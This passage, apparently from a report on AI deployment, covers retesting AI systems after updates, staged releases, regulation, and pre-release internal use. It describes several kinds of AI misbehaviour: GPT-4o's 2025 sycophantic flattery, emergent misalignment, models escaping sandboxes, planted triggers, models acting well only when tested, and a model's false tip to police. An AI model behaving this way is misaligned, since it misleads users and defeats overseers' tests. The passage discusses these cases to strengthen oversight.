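Suppose that on 1 June a company tests the fixed summariser, which has no memory, and a discharge agent that saves notes and procedures. It sees no dangerous failures in 3,000 trials of each. By the rule of three, it can be 95 percent confident that each product's rate of dangerous failures is below 0.1 percent on cases like those tested. Two hundred hospitals then start using each product.

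| On day thirty | Fixed summariser | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| What may have changed | Patients' notes and outside tools | The same, plus each hospital's saved notes and procedures |
| Different systems in use | One | Up to 200 |
| What the first test still measures | Failures on notes like those tested | Failures of a newly installed agent |
| How to undo a bad change | Restore the old tool or source | Restore an old memory and lose what the agent has learned since |
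| Likely benefit of a month's use | None until the next version | More tasks finished and fewer repeated instructions |

The summariser's 0.1 percent limit still applies if its notes and tools haven't changed much. The company would need 600,000 new trials to establish the same limit for the learning agent at every hospital, and the results would start to go out of date as soon as the agents saved anything new.

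The company could instead run a smaller test, putting 40 fixed questions to a snapshot of each agent every night. This takes 240,000 runs over the month and would probably catch a collapse like the refund agent's. But if all 40 answers are safe, the company can conclude only that the agent's failure rate is below about 7 percent, so it could easily miss a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. The company should also put the same questions to a copy of the agent with an empty memory. If only the working agent fails, its memory is probably the cause. If both fail, the company should look first at the tools and outside documents they share.

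## Updating a system that has already been approved

A frozen version keeps its faults until somebody replaces it. Suppose doctors notice that the hospital summariser drops changes of medication after long stays, and the company fine-tunes a new version on several thousand long stays to correct this. The new version is a different system from the one the company approved, so the company has to work out how much of its earlier evidence it can still use.

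### From a proposed change to a full release

The company should first write down what it is changing, what it expects to improve and what it expects to stay the same. It should also save a complete copy of the old version, including its standing instructions, filters and tool versions, because the weights alone wouldn't reproduce its behaviour.

Next, it runs both versions on the same notes and compares them case by case. If the old version wrote 950 acceptable summaries out of 1,000 and the new one writes 960, the new one may have fixed 30 summaries and spoiled 20 others. Doctors who have learned where the old version goes wrong won't expect those 20 failures, so somebody should read them before release.

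The company then gives the new version to a few hospitals, watches the results and adds more hospitals in stages. Suppose the system writes a million summaries a day and a new fault causes a dangerous omission in one of every 10,000. A full release would produce 100 of these omissions a day, while a release to 1 percent of users would produce one. But the company would then have only one case a day to reveal the fault, and only if a doctor noticed and reported it. Finding rare faults therefore takes long stages or close checking. The first hospitals should also differ from one another, for the same reason that test notes should come from many hospitals.

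It helps to decide in advance which results will make the company go back to the old version, because it's easy to explain away bad signs once a release is under way. But going back doesn't correct summaries already in patients' records, so the company needs a log of which version wrote each one. If the system saves notes or procedures, the old version may inherit the new one's unless the company also restores the old memory. And if the model belongs to a supplier that has retired the earlier version, the company may be unable to go back at all.

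### Which earlier test results still apply

An old test result still holds after an update if the update can't affect anything the result depended on. This is easy to judge for a new screen layout and much harder for new model weights.

| Change | Earlier results that still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New editing screen | Quality of the drafts | Whether doctors still catch errors |
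| New drug database | Drafts that never use the database | Drafts that do |
| New standing instructions | How hard it is to retrain the weights on a removed subject | Behaviour on every kind of case |
| Further fine-tuning | None for certain | Everything, starting with the worst possible failures |
| New pretrained model | None | Everything, including removed knowledge |

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could in principle change any output. The old test results are still some evidence, since a small amount of training on medical notes will probably leave most behaviour unchanged. But training on insecure code made some models misaligned in conversations that had nothing to do with code, so it isn't safe to retest only the subject of the new examples. A sensible compromise is to rerun all the automatic tests, which are cheap, and save the experts' time for results that changed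 and for failures that could kill somebody.

Developers often combine several changes in one version. Testing each change separately doesn't settle how they will behave together, as OpenAI found in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

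According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

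Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Let the reward for an answer be

R = (1 − w)q + wu,

where q is its score on the primary signal, u is how much users like it and w is the weight on their approval. A candid answer has q = 0.8 and u = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.6 and u = 0.9. The flattering answer earns more once w passes one third. If w starts at 0.2 and each of two changes adds 0.1, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Both together bring w to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

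OpenAI's offline tests, including most of those on behaviour, looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been added as a reward in training. A model that had learned to please its users was therefore likely to pass. This was a failure of stage separation, even if the test users were not the people whose ratings went into training.

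Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This part of the process worked well because OpenAI served the model from its own computers and still had the old version, so it could reverse the update for everyone within days.

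OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and to announce even subtle updates. Letting a tester's unease stop a release is probably the most useful change, because no list of tests will include every fault. The company will also have to accept some delays over concerns that prove unfounded.

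### What regulators require

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, a manufacturer ordinarily needs to submit a new application to make significant changes to a medical device. That would make regular retraining very slow, so the agency also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out future changes when it first applies. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes covered by an authorised plan need no further marketing application.

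According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended modifications, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact. The plan for the summariser might allow retraining every three months on notes from new hospitals, provided that omissions don't increase for any group of patients. A version that also recommended doses would do a different job and would need a new application.

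*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current final guidance. Such guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but predetermined change control plans themselves have a basis in a law that Congress passed in 2022.

A plan like this works only as well as the tests it names. The GPT-4o update was the kind of routine change that OpenAI could easily have described in advance, and it would have been allowed under a plan that named only the tests OpenAI was then using.

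Language models are also harder to cover in a plan, because a product can change through its prompts, its retrieval method or a supplier's model. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 and took comments until October 19. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that monitoring may have to include the underlying foundation model, and that the discussion paper sets no requirements. Relying on monitoring makes sense when doctors can see a fault and the company can reverse it, but much less sense when the fault is a missing allergy that nobody notices until the patient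 is harmed.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been more cautious. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not binding law, covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. It excludes models that learn in operation. An airline can still get an improved model, but the new version has to go through approval.

The EU AI Act falls between these two approaches. Providers must check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". This is either a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and affects the system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This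 resembles the American plan, but the Act explicitly allows for learning in use. It also requires providers to eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices do not yet apply. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

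### Versions that last a few hours

These procedures assume that a version lasts long enough to be worth examining. Some versions of Cursor's Composer model barely last that long, because it can get new weights every five hours.

The speed is partly a requirement of the training method. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains it for the company's autocomplete model, using a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

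0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. To improve the weights θ, the training program estimates the gradient of the average reward J,

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)],

where π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a when the user's code is in state s, and R is the reward. The estimate is correct only if the actions came from the model that is being improved. After each update, the company therefore has to release the new weights to collect fresh data. A one-day review would stretch a cycle of two hours to 26.

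The method improved Cursor's autocomplete model, which made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. However, the reward measures acceptance, and a programmer may accept code that contains a subtle mistake.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work will object. The argument is convincing for broken tool calls, but GPT-4o's users initially rewarded the fault. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, and feedback that slow will reveal less about a version the company replaces after five hours.

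OpenAI needed about two days of full use to become sure that its update was bad. At Composer's fastest pace of one release every five hours, nine or ten newer versions would have come out in that time, and engineers would have had to find out which one introduced the fault. Small losses can also accumulate, even though Cursor checks each version for significant regressions. If each version scored 0.05 percentage points lower on some test than the last, too little to notice, a month of releases at that pace would lower the score by about 7 points. Developers who update this often should compare each new version with a fixed reference from weeks earlier as well as with its predecessor. They should also keep some tests that use no data from user feedback.

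Rapid updates seem reasonable for autocomplete, where the user sees each suggestion and can ignore it, but much less reasonable for an agent that files forms or changes medical records.

### Models in use before their release

Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, and the commercial pressure to do so is strong. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. It raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

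A test run only before public release comes too late for a model already in use inside the company. Such a model can damage the company's own systems, and it can affect its successor by writing training code or filtering data. If it has an undetected fault, that fault may get into the next model before anyone outside the company has seen the first. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this could happen even through data that look harmless.

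Anthropic has started to put some checks on internal use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce further voluntary steps and propose principles for legislation.

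One of these steps is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic has committed to this wait, which it calls an experiment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry and may lengthen Anthropic's own. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

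A waiting period would slow AI development only modestly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both delays are medians from a very uncertain model.

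Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether Anthropic follows the rule. Research on alignment and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides what belongs in that category. A better data filter, for instance, could make the next model both safer and more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker* also notes that Amodei's essay mentions no published log of which jobs used the new model. Having the independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic check such a log would answer much of this objection.

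### What a waiting period can detect

Waiting finds nothing unless somebody is looking. If a fault shows itself λ times a day and each occurrence has a probability q of being noticed, the chance of discovering it within T days is

1 − e^(−λqT).

If the fault occurs once a day on average and each occurrence has a 1 percent chance of being noticed, the developer has a 13 percent chance of finding it within 14 days and a 59 percent chance within 90 days. If better monitoring raises the chance of noticing each occurrence to 10 percent, the chance of finding the fault within 14 days rises to 75 percent. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from reading transcripts than from waiting longer.

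Two weeks should be enough to find common and obvious faults, such as a model that flatters nearly everyone or often tries to leave its sandbox. It is also enough to rerun most automatic tests and fix any problems found. It may not be enough to find rare misconduct, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

For some faults, λ is zero during the wait, so no amount of monitoring will find them. An agent whose behaviour deteriorates after months of saved memories won't have those memories yet. A planted response may need a cue that no employee types, and a model that can detect tests may behave well until real customers use it. The wait also can't show how the public will use a model that only employees have tried. A developer can look for some of these faults by simulating long use or inviting outside testers, but after the 14 days it will still need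 to release the update in stages and have a working way to undo it.
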